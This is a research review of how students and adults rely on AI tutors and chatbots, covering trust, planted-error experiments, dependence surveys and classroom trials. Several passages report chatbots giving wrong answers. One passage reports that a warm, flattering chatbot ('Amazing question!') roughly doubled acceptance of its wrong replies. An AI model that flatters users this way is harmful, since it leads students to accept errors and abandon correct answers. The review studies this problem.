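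People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. After a wrong answer, each standard deviation of extra trust lowered the odds of choosing the right option by about 31%, which would reduce a 30% chance to about 23%. After a right answer, the same extra trust would raise a 70% chance to about 80%. People with more trust apparently accepted more of the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, and were no better at telling them apart.

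Knowledge of chatbots, which the researchers call chatbot literacy, was more useful. When the chatbot was wrong, each extra standard deviation of literacy raised the odds of answering correctly by about half, but there was no significant effect when the chatbot was right. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' statistics experiment, learners with less chatbot experience were less likely to report planted errors. Pitts and colleagues found no such link with knowledge of AI, but they asked students to rate broad abilities, such as understanding AI's risks, and had a quarter as many participants.

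People who said they were familiar with a question's topic did worse after the chatbot gave a wrong answer. Knowledge may still protect people, since they can feel familiar with a topic without knowing the answer. For example, the study with elephants became better known than the earlier one with dolphins, so someone who half remembered it might find the wrong answer convincing. A student who vaguely remembers a rule about decimals could be misled in the same way. But people rated their familiarity after answering, so agreeing with the chatbot may also have made the topic feel more familiar.

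Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open them. Opening more websites did not predict more right answers, but people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. Websites often disagreed on these questions, so this may not apply to school algebra, where a textbook usually gives a definitive answer.

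The researchers measured trust and chatbot literacy at the end, so participants who caught the chatbot's errors may have lowered their trust ratings as a result. The effect of tone is easier to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned half the participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot's answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. Participants' accuracy was not significantly lower with the warm chatbot, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's answer often chose another wrong one. Still, many AI tutors are designed to sound encouraging, and this may make students more likely to accept their errors.

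#### Why repeated errors may not reduce trust

In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people became suspicious of a chatbot's repeated bad advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in a conversation, and only if the person was already confident of the true answer.

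These results are rather discouraging for struggling students, who are less likely to be confident of the right answer. Homework often lacks immediate feedback, so a student may use a faulty tutor for weeks before a marked test reveals the problem. Exercises that show the right answer straight away could help, provided the answer doesn't come from the same chatbot.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. When they had access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, although the advice was usually wrong. They became more confident and gave up some answers they would have got right alone. The experiments were not about tutoring, but for students, admitting that they are lost is often the first step towards asking a teacher for help.

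### Trained tutors and lay people

If knowledge protects people from wrong advice, trained tutors should resist it better than members of the public. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. By the standard they learned, praise is better when it connects a specific success to the student's effort, and "Good job" alone is weak. GPT-4 advised them on most messages and was right 80% of the time.

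The table averages the four versions of the task that included AI advice.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Accepted right advice | 82% | 89% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 70% | 80% |

The tutors accepted wrong advice less often than the lay people did, but they also accepted correct advice less often. Since most of the advice was correct, they ended up slightly less accurate. They seem to have been more sceptical in general and only a little better at picking out the errors. If the AI had been wrong more often, their scepticism would have been more useful.

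The acceptance rates overstate how much the wrong advice misled people. Without AI, tutors judging the same kind of message made the wrong choice 52% of the time and lay people 54%, so the AI's errors added about 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for lay people. Written explanations made both groups more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. AI tutors explain nearly everything they tell students, so their errors usually come with explanations that make them more persuasive.

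Chen and colleagues call the tutors experts, but the tutors were no better than lay people at this task without AI. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the lay people, so training may not explain the difference in scepticism. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how expertise affects scepticism.

### Copying, checking and correcting

Besides accepting or rejecting a tutor's answer, students can try the problem first, ask for an explanation or test the reply. Yi and colleagues recorded these choices during lessons in Python and game theory. They randomly gave 212 of 318 students access to GPT-4o and barred the other 106 from using any such tool. Annotators then read the assignment logs, including what students had written before asking for help, and sorted the students with access into five groups.

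| Behaviour | What the student did | Game theory | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Did not use GPT for the assignment | 33 | 5 |
| Rote adoption | Asked for answers without trying first and used them directly | 47 | 28 |
| Active trial | Tried problems before asking | 47 | 16 |
| Verification | Checked or questioned GPT's answers | 7 | 5 |
| Error correction | Replaced GPT's wrong answers with right ones | 24 | 0 |

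The labels simplify what students did. A student who both copied and corrected answers could be labeled a corrector, because the annotators' rules gave correction priority. Python students had little chance to earn that label, since GPT made almost no mistakes on their assignment.

#### Who used GPT actively

Yi and colleagues call the last three behaviours "proactive and critical engagement", and better-prepared students were more likely to show them. The researchers measured prior knowledge of the groundwork for each course with a five-minute quiz and divided the scores into three levels. In game theory, students were about 16 percentage points more likely to engage this way for each step up in prior knowledge, and about 17 points more likely for each step up in university ranking, which also had three levels. In Python, the link with prior knowledge was significant, but the link with ranking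 was not significant in the main analysis.

Students with more prior knowledge also did better on the exam, which they took without GPT. In Python, each step up in prior knowledge was associated with 2.75 more exam points. When Yi and colleagues adjusted for whether students had used GPT actively, the difference fell to 1.88 points, so active use accounted for about 32% of the link between prior knowledge and exam scores.

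| Link with exam score | Game theory | Python |
|---|---|---|
| University ranking | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| Prior knowledge | 18.9% | 31.7% |

These percentages are shares of the link between students' background and their exam scores, not of all the differences in those scores. Even in Python, most of the link did not run through behaviour. The Python estimate for university ranking is especially uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero effect through behaviour.

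The percentages also don't show that active use caused the higher scores. Students chose how to use GPT, and those who have understood the lesson find it easier to attempt a problem before asking. A student who can correct GPT's wrong answer also already knows something that the exam will probably test. Teaching struggling students to try to correct GPT's answers might therefore help them much less than the comparison suggests.

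#### What the random assignment shows

Access to GPT was randomly assigned, so it is possible to test fairly whether it helped some students more than others. The estimated benefit on the exam was somewhat larger for better-prepared students, but the difference was not significant in either course and was close to zero in game theory. Yi and colleagues therefore treat this result as exploratory.

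In game theory, access to GPT raised the assignment marks of students with less prior knowledge significantly more than those of students who knew more. This narrowed the gap between the two groups while they had GPT, but there was no sign of a narrower gap on the exam.

#### When GPT was wrong

The game theory assignment also recorded what students did with wrong answers. GPT-4o was accurate on easy questions, much less accurate on medium ones, and somewhat better on hard ones than on medium ones. Students corrected its wrong answers much more often on easy questions than on medium or hard ones. Even on easy questions, most corrections matched a right answer that GPT-4o gave later. Students' own corrections were less common, and there were almost none on hard questions.

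One student had entered the right answer, then changed it to a wrong one that GPT suggested. An AI tutor can therefore lead a student to abandon a correct answer they aren't sure of, as well as leave an existing mistake uncorrected.

Copying depended on the problem as well as the student. About a third of students took an answer from GPT without making a real attempt on the first game theory problem, and more than 80% did so on the last. Struggling students probably find more problems hard, so they might copy more often than their classmates even if both groups would copy equally often on problems they found equally hard.

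The set-up may have encouraged copying. Students had 20 minutes for the assignment, which they generally felt was too short, and could earn a bonus for scoring well quickly. But students also do plenty of real homework in a hurry. Compared with the control group, students with GPT became less worried about inaccurate answers over the session, so about an hour of use seems to have reassured them.

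Yi and colleagues later gave the assignment questions to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2026. Newer models did clearly better on the medium and hard game theory questions. Students using them would meet fewer errors of this kind, but the experiment can't show whether they would be better at catching the rest.

### Conversation records

In an experiment, researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. Records of ordinary use show a more natural mix of right and wrong advice, but they make it harder to tell what students believed. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines 315 conversations between 182 American college students and ChatGPT-4 in autumn 2023. ChatGPT was less than a year old then, so the study is now mostly useful as history.

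For half an hour, the chatbot replaced the human peer leaders the students were used to working with and helped with quiz questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. Zheng and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o, to label whether the chatbot's replies were correct and relevant and whether the student followed them. Its labels matched human labels in more than 85% of a small set of test cases.

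Following wrong advice to a wrong answer was rare:

- In 66 conversations (21%), the student followed correct, relevant advice and still got the quiz question wrong.
- In 46 (15%), the student ignored correct, relevant advice and got the question wrong.
- In 13 (4%), the student followed incorrect advice and got the question wrong.

Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that students did not rely on AI too much. But wrong advice can cause few failures because there is little of it. The chatbot was wrong in only 56 conversations, and students followed its advice in 30 of them, or 54%. They followed correct, relevant advice in 62% of cases. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so students were not clearly less likely to follow wrong advice.

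Seventeen of the 30 students who followed wrong advice still answered the quiz question correctly. Some of the advice may have been only partly wrong. In one conversation, the chatbot gave two answers to the same calculation, −617.00 and the correct −618.67, and the researchers counted the reply as wrong because it contradicted itself.

The most common failure shows that students need knowledge to use even correct advice. One student asked the chatbot for the formula that relates heat to entropy and got the right one, heat divided by temperature. He then divided 100 by 20, probably using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. Another student correctly divided 100 by 293. A more accurate chatbot would not have prevented the first student's mistake, but a tutor that asked to see his next step might have.

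The study can't show whether struggling students were more likely to follow wrong advice, because it did not measure what students knew beforehand. Students were more likely to follow the chatbot when their message closely resembled the quiz question, when they spent longer on the conversation and when the language was more complex. In 78% of the test conversations, the best statistical models correctly predicted whether the student followed the advice, compared with 52% for always guessing that the student did. But the models did not separate good advice from bad.

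#### When students know the answer is wrong

Students may keep relying on an AI tutor even after they notice an error. In late 2023, Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, gave 37 students in a beginners' programming course an exercise in which they had to find a flaw in some Java code and write a few lines that would trigger it. The students could ask GPT-3.5 for help, but only seven of the 80 solutions it offered worked.

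A checker immediately showed students whether each attempt had failed. Even so, many became stuck in a cycle of submitting the chatbot's code, seeing an error, asking the chatbot to fix it and submitting another wrong version. Of the 23 students who used the chatbot, 17 asked it for a complete solution at least once. Of the submissions made after an exchange with the chatbot, 54% were essentially identical to its code. Only two messages asked the chatbot to explain an answer the student had found to be wrong.

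These students knew the answers were wrong but had trouble finding another way forward. Their behaviour resembles that of pupils who click through a rule-based tutor's hints, except that these students never reach a final hint. A detection rate can therefore overstate how well students are protected, because a student who notices an error but can only ask the same tutor again may waste a great deal of time even if she never believes anything false.

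Students who found the course hard were no more likely to ask for full solutions. If anything, those who found it easy asked for them more, but that link was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Regular users of AI were significantly less likely to ask for general information about a concept. Only 23 students used the chatbot, so these results are suggestive at best, but they don't support the idea that copying is mainly a habit of weak students.

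#### How students catch errors

In the conversations that *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes, students who catch a mistake already have something to compare the answer with. ChatGPT told one student that the average of some scores was 11. The student, who already had the right number, replied, "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologised and corrected itself.

Model answers can supply that comparison. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a computing student wrote that some code removed items that were not strings of text, when it actually removed the strings, and an AI tutor approved the answer. The student noticed only when the tutor later showed model answers, and then excused the tutor's mistake as "expected" because AI "doesn't remember a lot". Other students in the study also tended to play down tutors' mistakes, especially when the tutor admitted them. An apology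 may therefore lead students to keep trusting a tutor more than they should.

Larger records show that students seldom object. *StudentBench* (2026) studied AI tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and gave students a button to disagree with a practice answer. They disputed 523 of 21,769 answered mathematics problems (2.4%) and 120 of 23,694 verbal ones (0.5%). Nobody checked whether the disputed answers were wrong, so these figures don't measure how often students caught errors. The rates could be low because the tutors were nearly always right, because students missed the tutors' errors, or because students didn't bother to press the button.

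A 2024 study of beginners who programmed with AI, by Prather and colleagues, provides some more direct evidence that errors affect weaker students differently. According to the review *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), the stronger beginners could ignore poor suggestions, while the suggestions could mislead struggling students further.

### Predictors compared

The table lists the main predictors. Only the chatbot's tone was randomly assigned, so the other results are associations and may have other causes. The results also concern different outcomes, including following a wrong answer, copying, and failing to check. Percentage changes in odds are for an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor.

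| Predictor | Study | Design | Sample | Direction and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated programming literacy | Pitts and colleagues | Planted errors, survey before the task | 50 undergraduates | No significant link with following wrong advice; less rejection of right advice (r = −0.44) |
| Self-efficacy and need for cognition | Pitts and colleagues | Same | Same | No significant link with following wrong advice; less rejection of right advice (r = −0.31 for each) |
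| Trust in the chatbot used | Pitts and colleagues | Planted errors, survey after the task | Same | More wrong advice followed (r = 0.44) |
| General trust in chatbots | *The Decision to Verify* | Chatbot wrong on half the questions, survey after the task | 199 adults | Odds of a right answer after a wrong reply 31% lower |
| Chatbot literacy | *The Decision to Verify* | Same | Same | Odds of a right answer after a wrong reply 51% higher |
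| Self-rated familiarity with the topic | *The Decision to Verify* | Same errors, rating after each question | Same | Odds of a right answer after a wrong reply 36% lower |
| Warm chatbot | *The Decision to Verify* | Random assignment | Same | Odds of agreeing with a wrong reply about doubled |
| Training as a tutor | Chen and colleagues | AI advice wrong 20% of the time | 47 tutors, 48 lay people | Less wrong advice accepted (70% against 80%), but also less right advice (82% against 89%) |
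| Prior knowledge, by quiz | Yi and colleagues | Logs of students with GPT | 212 university students | More trying, checking or correcting; about 16 points per level in game theory |
| University ranking | Yi and colleagues | Same | Same | More trying, checking or correcting; about 17 points per level in game theory, unclear in Python |
| Message close to the quiz question | Zheng and colleagues | Conversation records | 315 conversations | More advice followed, right or wrong; the strongest predictor in their model |
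| Finding the course hard | Rahe and Maalej | Logs of a programming exercise | 23 chatbot users | Smaller share of requests for full solutions (rank correlation −0.47), not significant after correction |

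## Surveys and interviews: why students say they rely on AI

Conversation records show what students typed but seldom why. Researchers can ask students about their motives, their stress and the errors they noticed but never mentioned to the chatbot. They learn much less about the errors students missed. Suppose one student gets 10 wrong answers from AI in a term and notices 6, while her classmate gets 20 and notices 3. She will report twice as many errors as he does, although she missed 4 and he missed 17. To find out whether students accept wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers were wrong, for example by planting the errors themselves.

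### Students know that AI makes mistakes

Ibitoye and Popoola (2026), in *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, surveyed 225 computing students between February and April 2026. Incorrect or confusing answers were the most common difficulty, reported by 83.87% of respondents. However, this result may rest on only 31 students. The paper gives 166 as the number of students who answered the rating questions, but no whole number out of 166 comes to 83.87%, while 26 out of 31 does, and the other percentages for difficulties also fit 31. The students' written answers are consistent with this finding, as 46 of the 106 difficulties they described involved incorrect, invented or contradictory information.

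Far fewer students mentioned checking. Of 111 mentions of useful strategies, 46 were about giving the chatbot more context and only 16 were about verification. But the question asked for the most effective way of "getting useful results", which invites tips on prompting. The verification example that Ibitoye and Popoola quote also comes from a student who uses the chatbot to check answers when there is no answer key, and who seems to trust the chatbot more than check it.

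Students' own descriptions suggest that many judge an answer by how it looks. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. Just over half of the 96 usable comments described judging the answer on reading it, for example as illogical, too general or far from what the student expected. The other 46% described some kind of check. About 70% of those checks, or about a third of all comments, used something outside the chatbot, such as lecture slides or a test run of the code, and the rest used the same model again.

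Asking the model again can expose a guess that changes each time, but not a mistake it makes consistently. Some students also thought the model searches a database and invents an answer when it finds nothing. A student who believes this might be careful with obscure topics but trust the model on ordinary algebra, where it can also be wrong.

Even students who keep a record of their corrections seldom mention factual errors. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Shakiba and Chaffey analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students documented 962 exchanges with AI. The students reported stepping in 172 times, usually to change the output or rewrite their prompt. About 29 of these (16.9%) involved a correctness problem, while 74.4% involved output that didn't suit the task. The journals can't show whether the AI made few outright mistakes or made more that the students missed.

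Students also need to understand an answer to judge it. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), more than 70% of students recognised AI's limitations, but only 40.6% felt confident explaining its output.

### Why students carry on anyway

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, asked 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada what they do when they can't check an answer. The students spent a semester building a web application in teams, in a course that encouraged them to use AI. The researchers gave them three surveys and then held four 90-minute focus groups with eight of the 16 teams. One researcher coded the transcripts and written answers, and worked out the main themes in discussion with the others.

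Some students in one focus group knew that the AI could be wrong but relied on it anyway. When the moderator asked what students did with information they didn't know how to validate, one said they would "try to keep going". Another answered "Cross your fingers", and four others nodded.

The students gave mostly practical reasons. Deadlines were short, and asking the AI was quicker than asking a teammate or teacher. One student said nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason to distrust it. Another, stuck on a problem, tried a second AI model and got much the same answers. Several felt ashamed of depending on AI or stopped caring about the project, which left them less motivated to learn what they were missing.

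These students had passed earlier programming courses, and almost all rated themselves as confident programmers, so they weren't struggling in the usual sense. However, 20 of the 43 had no experience of web development. Students who already knew the tools described reviewing the AI's code and catching its mistakes. This supports the idea that knowledge of the particular topic matters more than general ability, though the study didn't measure how many mistakes students caught.

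Some students changed their habits during the course. After its project failed, one team spent three hours watching videos about its software framework, and only then concluded that the AI couldn't handle the framework alone. Another student relied on AI less after the teachers reduced the workload, because there was time to look things up.

Cassee and colleagues can't say how common any of this was, and students in a group may simply agree with their friends. In choosing teams for the focus groups, the teaching team also preferred those with no serious conflict and no members who failed to contribute, so the groups may have missed some of the students who were doing worst.

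The same study gives a good reason to be careful with rating scales. Almost all the students agreed that AI saved time or helped their team reach its goals, and these ratings barely reflected the problems they described in the focus groups. Students also repeatedly denied letting AI decide how their software was structured, but one had asked it which files the program needed and what to put in them, which determines much of the structure.

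### Confidence, stress, grades and planning

Larger surveys can show whether students who report more difficulties also report more reliance. Zhang (2026) surveyed 428 students at five Chinese universities for *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students*. Alqahtani (2026) surveyed 227 students in Riyadh, most of them in health sciences, for *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* covers medical students.

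In *Adolescents' use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork*, Klarin, Hoff and colleagues (2024) studied executive function, the mental skills used to plan, concentrate and control impulses. They surveyed 385 Swedish pupils with an average age of 14 and, nearly a year later, 359 older pupils with an average age of 17.

| What students reported | Study | Link with AI |
|---|---|---|
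| Higher academic self-efficacy | Zhang | Less dependence (r = −0.42) |
| Higher academic self-efficacy | Alqahtani | More dependence (β = 0.25, adjusted for AI use and background) |
| More academic stress | Zhang | More dependence (r = 0.41) |
| More general stress | *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* | More dependence (ρ = 0.28) |
| More executive function problems, age 14 | Klarin and colleagues | More common among AI users (d = 0.37); ChatGPT rated more useful for finishing work (r = 0.44) |
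| More executive function problems, age 17 | Klarin and colleagues | No significant difference between users and non-users; AI rated more useful for finishing work (r = 0.29) |
| Higher grades (from school records), age 14 | Klarin and colleagues | No significant link with frequency of use (r = −0.05) |

Most of these links are small or moderate. A correlation of −0.42 means that differences in self-efficacy account for about 18% of the differences in dependence scores.

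#### Why the self-efficacy results conflict

The Chinese and Saudi surveys had opposite results, and other research is also divided. Alqahtani cites a study of 1,142 Chinese undergraduates in which more confident students were less dependent, and another Chinese study that found the reverse. An earlier paper by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found only an indirect link between confidence and dependence, through academic stress and what students expected AI to do for their performance.

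The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict. One of Zhang's items measures whether students believe they can do well "through my own efforts". The Riyadh scale measures more general confidence about managing academic challenges and reaching goals. A student who always has AI available could feel confident about meeting those challenges and still doubt that she could manage alone.

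Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. That would raise their scores for both confidence and dependence, creating a positive link between the two. It could have inflated the Saudi result, but it can't explain the negative link in China.

#### Finishing work rather than understanding it

The executive function results are more consistent. In the older Swedish group, teachers also rated the pupils' executive function, and their ratings had the same correlation with how useful pupils found AI for finishing work as the pupils' own ratings did (r = 0.29). The link therefore doesn't come only from pupils who judge themselves harshly. Pupils with more executive function problems didn't find AI significantly more useful for explaining concepts. They were slightly more likely to prefer asking AI over trying a hard problem themselves (r = 0.21 with their own ratings and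 0.19 with their teachers'), much like the pupils who clicked through a rule-based tutor's hints to reach the answer.

The younger group gives much weaker evidence. Only 57 of its 385 pupils used AI for schoolwork, and the correlation of 0.44 comes from the 40 who used ChatGPT. With so few pupils, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.66. The same small group showed no link with grades, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. AI use has also become far more common since these surveys.

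### What dependence scales measure

A high score on a dependence scale doesn't necessarily mean that AI is harming the student. *Trust, Usefulness, and Dependency on AI in Programming* (Hernandez, Canlas and colleagues, 2025) measured dependency among 508 first-year students in the Philippines with two statements: that AI tools are an important part of how the student programs, and that the student often uses them. A student who uses AI every day but checks everything it produces would get the top score. The study counted the statement closest to the ordinary meaning of dependence, about relying on AI for tasks the student might struggle with alone, as a measure of trust.

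Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that measures throughout the field mix different kinds of reliance. One scale combined difficulty in stopping, seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and preferring it as a source of information. Difficulty in stopping may reflect poor self-control, and seeing ChatGPT as a friend may reflect emotional attachment, but preferring it for information may only mean that students find it useful. Adding these up can give the same total to students with very different habits.

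The difference between use and dependence also shows up in Alqahtani's results. Students who scored higher on dependence were more confident, but those who used AI for one to four hours a day were less confident than those who used it for under an hour. Students who used it for more than four hours did not differ significantly from the under-an-hour group. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) gives a reason to separate use from dependence, arguing that frequent use may support learning, while a need for reassurance from AI may reflect insecurity.

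Some dependence scales also partly measure the same factors that researchers then link to dependence. Zhang's scale includes an item about feeling anxious when AI is unavailable. Anxious students are more likely to agree with it, so they will tend to score higher on dependence even if they use AI no differently from anyone else.

None of the dependence items quoted here asks whether the AI's advice was right, so these scales don't measure overreliance.

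### Does struggling cause reliance, or the reverse?

A link between low confidence and dependence has at least three possible explanations, and the surveys can't choose between them.

The most obvious explanation is that struggling leads to reliance. A student who doubts that he can do the work becomes stressed, sees AI as more useful and relies on it more. Zhang proposes this sequence, and the data fit it, although the path through stress alone accounts for only about 20% of the estimated total effect. Zhang measured confidence and stress three weeks before dependence, but he measured each only once, so the data can't show which came first. A student who had lost confidence because he had depended on AI for two years would produce the same pattern.

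Relying on AI could also cause students to struggle. PsyPost's *How leaning too heavily on artificial intelligence fuels student burnout* describes Wenlong Wang and colleagues' theory that students who let AI solve their problems miss the experience of mastering them, and so come to doubt themselves. The Canadian students described a similar pattern, in which they ended up with code they couldn't understand and asked AI to fix it. But success with AI can also raise confidence. Alqahtani cites a study of 200 science and engineering undergraduates. Those who wrote with an AI tutor reported higher self-efficacy than those with traditional support, especially if they were lower achievers, though their confidence may have grown faster than their ability.

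A third factor, such as time pressure, could cause both the reliance on AI and the poor test results. A student with a job and three deadlines may copy answers because she is short of time and do badly on tests for the same reason. Poor planning could also cause both, since a student who starts his homework at midnight has less time to learn and more reason to ask for the answer.

If time pressure were the only shared cause linking dependence and self-efficacy, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with time pressure. To produce Zhang's −0.42, time pressure would need a correlation of about 0.65 with dependence and −0.65 with self-efficacy. Correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 would produce only −0.16. Time pressure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, though several shared causes together might.

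The Canadian course offers some evidence that time pressure plays a role, since at least one student relied less on AI after the workload fell. But the teachers also gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI, and the students had learned more about web development by then, so either of these could also have contributed.

#### What a repeated survey could settle

Researchers could learn more by asking the same students about both things several times. Let *R*₁ and *S*₁ be a student's reliance and level of struggling in October, and *R*₂ and *S*₂ the same measures in January. A basic model is:

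*R*₂ = *pR*₁ + *qS*₁

*S*₂ = *uS*₁ + *vR*₁

The terms *p* and *u* allow for the tendency of struggling and reliance to stay the same. If *q* is positive, students who struggled more in October rely on AI more in January than their earlier reliance would predict. If *v* is positive, heavier reliance predicts more struggling later. Both *q* and *v* could be positive, which would mean a vicious circle. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* reports that studies of smartphone addiction and depression have found links in both directions.

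Three or more survey rounds would be better than two, because researchers could then compare each student with her own average. They could test whether she relies on AI more than usual after a month of struggling more than usual. A lasting trait, such as poor planning, couldn't produce that pattern by itself. Exam season still could produce it, so researchers should also ask about workload.

Such studies are rare. Most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed surveyed students only once. One did test links over time between AI dependence and adolescents' mental health problems, but those are different from struggling at school.

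Even a good repeated survey would be limited by its questions. Researchers could measure how much students struggle by testing them without AI, instead of asking how confident they feel. They could also include a few exercises with planted errors in each round to see whether students who fall behind become more likely to accept wrong answers, or only use AI more often. To test time pressure directly, a school could randomly give some classes longer deadlines and see whether those students copy less.

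## Classroom trials: whether struggling students gain or lose overall

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which students get an AI tutor and then test everyone without it, so a clear difference in scores shows the tutor's effect. Surveys can't show whether relying on AI makes students struggle or struggling makes them rely on AI.

But that difference combines what students learned from right answers, what they lost to wrong ones and what they would have learned by working the problems out themselves. Suppose practising alone teaches a student 0.5 units per problem. Maya's tutor is always right, but she copies every answer and learns nothing. Tom reads every reply carefully, but his tutor is wrong half the time and he notices only half of its errors. With the values used earlier, where a right answer adds 1 unit and an unnoticed error removes 2, he averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 ×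 0.5 × 2 = 0. Both learn 0.5 units less per problem than they would have alone. Their test scores look the same, even though Maya needs a tutor that makes her do the work and Tom needs a more accurate one.

Good trials are also scarce. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), a post by Accelerate, an American nonprofit that commissions research on tutoring, describes a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Only 20 gave strong evidence that a tool had caused a change in learning, and none of those studies took place in American schools. Some large American trials have appeared since the review.

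### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classrooms to practise with textbooks and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints. Teachers helped write the hint version's instructions, which included the correct solutions and told it not to give direct answers.

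Each class had four 90-minute sessions on different maths topics. In each session, the teacher reviewed the topic, students practised with whatever help their class had, and then they took a test on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Practice and test scores both counted towards students' grades.

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
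| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These differences are relative, so if students without AI averaged 50 points on the test, those who had practised with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 41.5.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Its method was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8%, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Most students just asked for the answer, and many copied wrong ones onto their practice sheets. Students with the hint version scored about 53% higher on the practice problems than those with the plain chatbot (2.27 / 1.48 = 1.53). The plain chatbot's errors probably explain part of that gap, though the hints may also have helped.

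It is harder to tell whether the errors also lowered the later test scores. Students who learned a wrong method could have done worse, because the test problems needed the same methods as the practice problems. But students who copy only the final answer don't learn the method, right or wrong. Bastani and colleagues mainly blame students' use of the chatbot as a "crutch".

The results from the hint version can't settle this. Unlike the plain chatbot, that version withheld answers and had the correct solutions, and either change could have prevented the loss. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed another group with a chatbot that gave answers and was always right.

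The main results are averages for all students, so they don't show whether weaker students lost more. Students who used the plain chatbot wrongly thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those who used the hint version thought they had done significantly better on the test than they had. A struggling student who mistakenly thinks he understands a topic has little reason to ask his teacher about it.

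Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, so errors should now cause much less of the harm. But copying could cause more of it, because students who copy from an accurate chatbot can get good homework marks without doing any of the work.

### When right answers replace effort

Records from ALEKS, an online maths program, suggest this is already happening. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of nearly three years of these records. Students appeared to finish problems faster while learning less. The changes grew steadily, but only on problems that are easy to hand to AI, and they disappeared when students were supervised. The researchers couldn't see what else was on students' screens, so they can't prove AI was responsible. But a general decline in students' ability or motivation would probably have affected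 other problems too.

How much a student loses by copying depends on what he would have learned alone. In Yi and colleagues' Python lesson, students who copied did about as well on the exam as those who had no AI. A struggling student who would otherwise spend the session stuck may lose less by copying than a strong student who would have solved the problems.

Lehmann and colleagues (2024) studied coding classes in *AI Meets the Classroom* and found that language models widened the gap between students with low and high prior knowledge. As Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) note in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, the study linked learning gains to asking for explanations but not to asking for solutions. This is only a correlation, since students chose how to use the models. Students also need to understand part of a problem to ask a good question about it, so beginners may have little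 to ask for except the solution.

### A tutor whose messages teachers checked

In the Turkish trial, nobody checked the AI tutor's answers before students saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which people did. Eedi is an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a Google model with extra training in teaching. This trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

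Whenever a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave help and then asked the same question again. For 91 students, the help was a pre-written hint about the mistake they had probably made. The other 74 chatted with either a qualified teacher working alone or LearnLM supervised by a teacher, and the platform chose between them at random for each session. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

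| | Pre-written hint | Teacher alone | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered at least one later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning because students answered that question before receiving any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over the hints is 10 percentage points there, compared with nearly 28 on the second attempt. Its advantage over teachers working alone could be zero, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

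#### What the supervisors removed

The LearnLM team found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. But supervisors could correct errors before students saw them, and no group used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial can't measure how much harm uncorrected errors would have done. In effect, the team compared teachers working alone with teachers who had an AI assistant.

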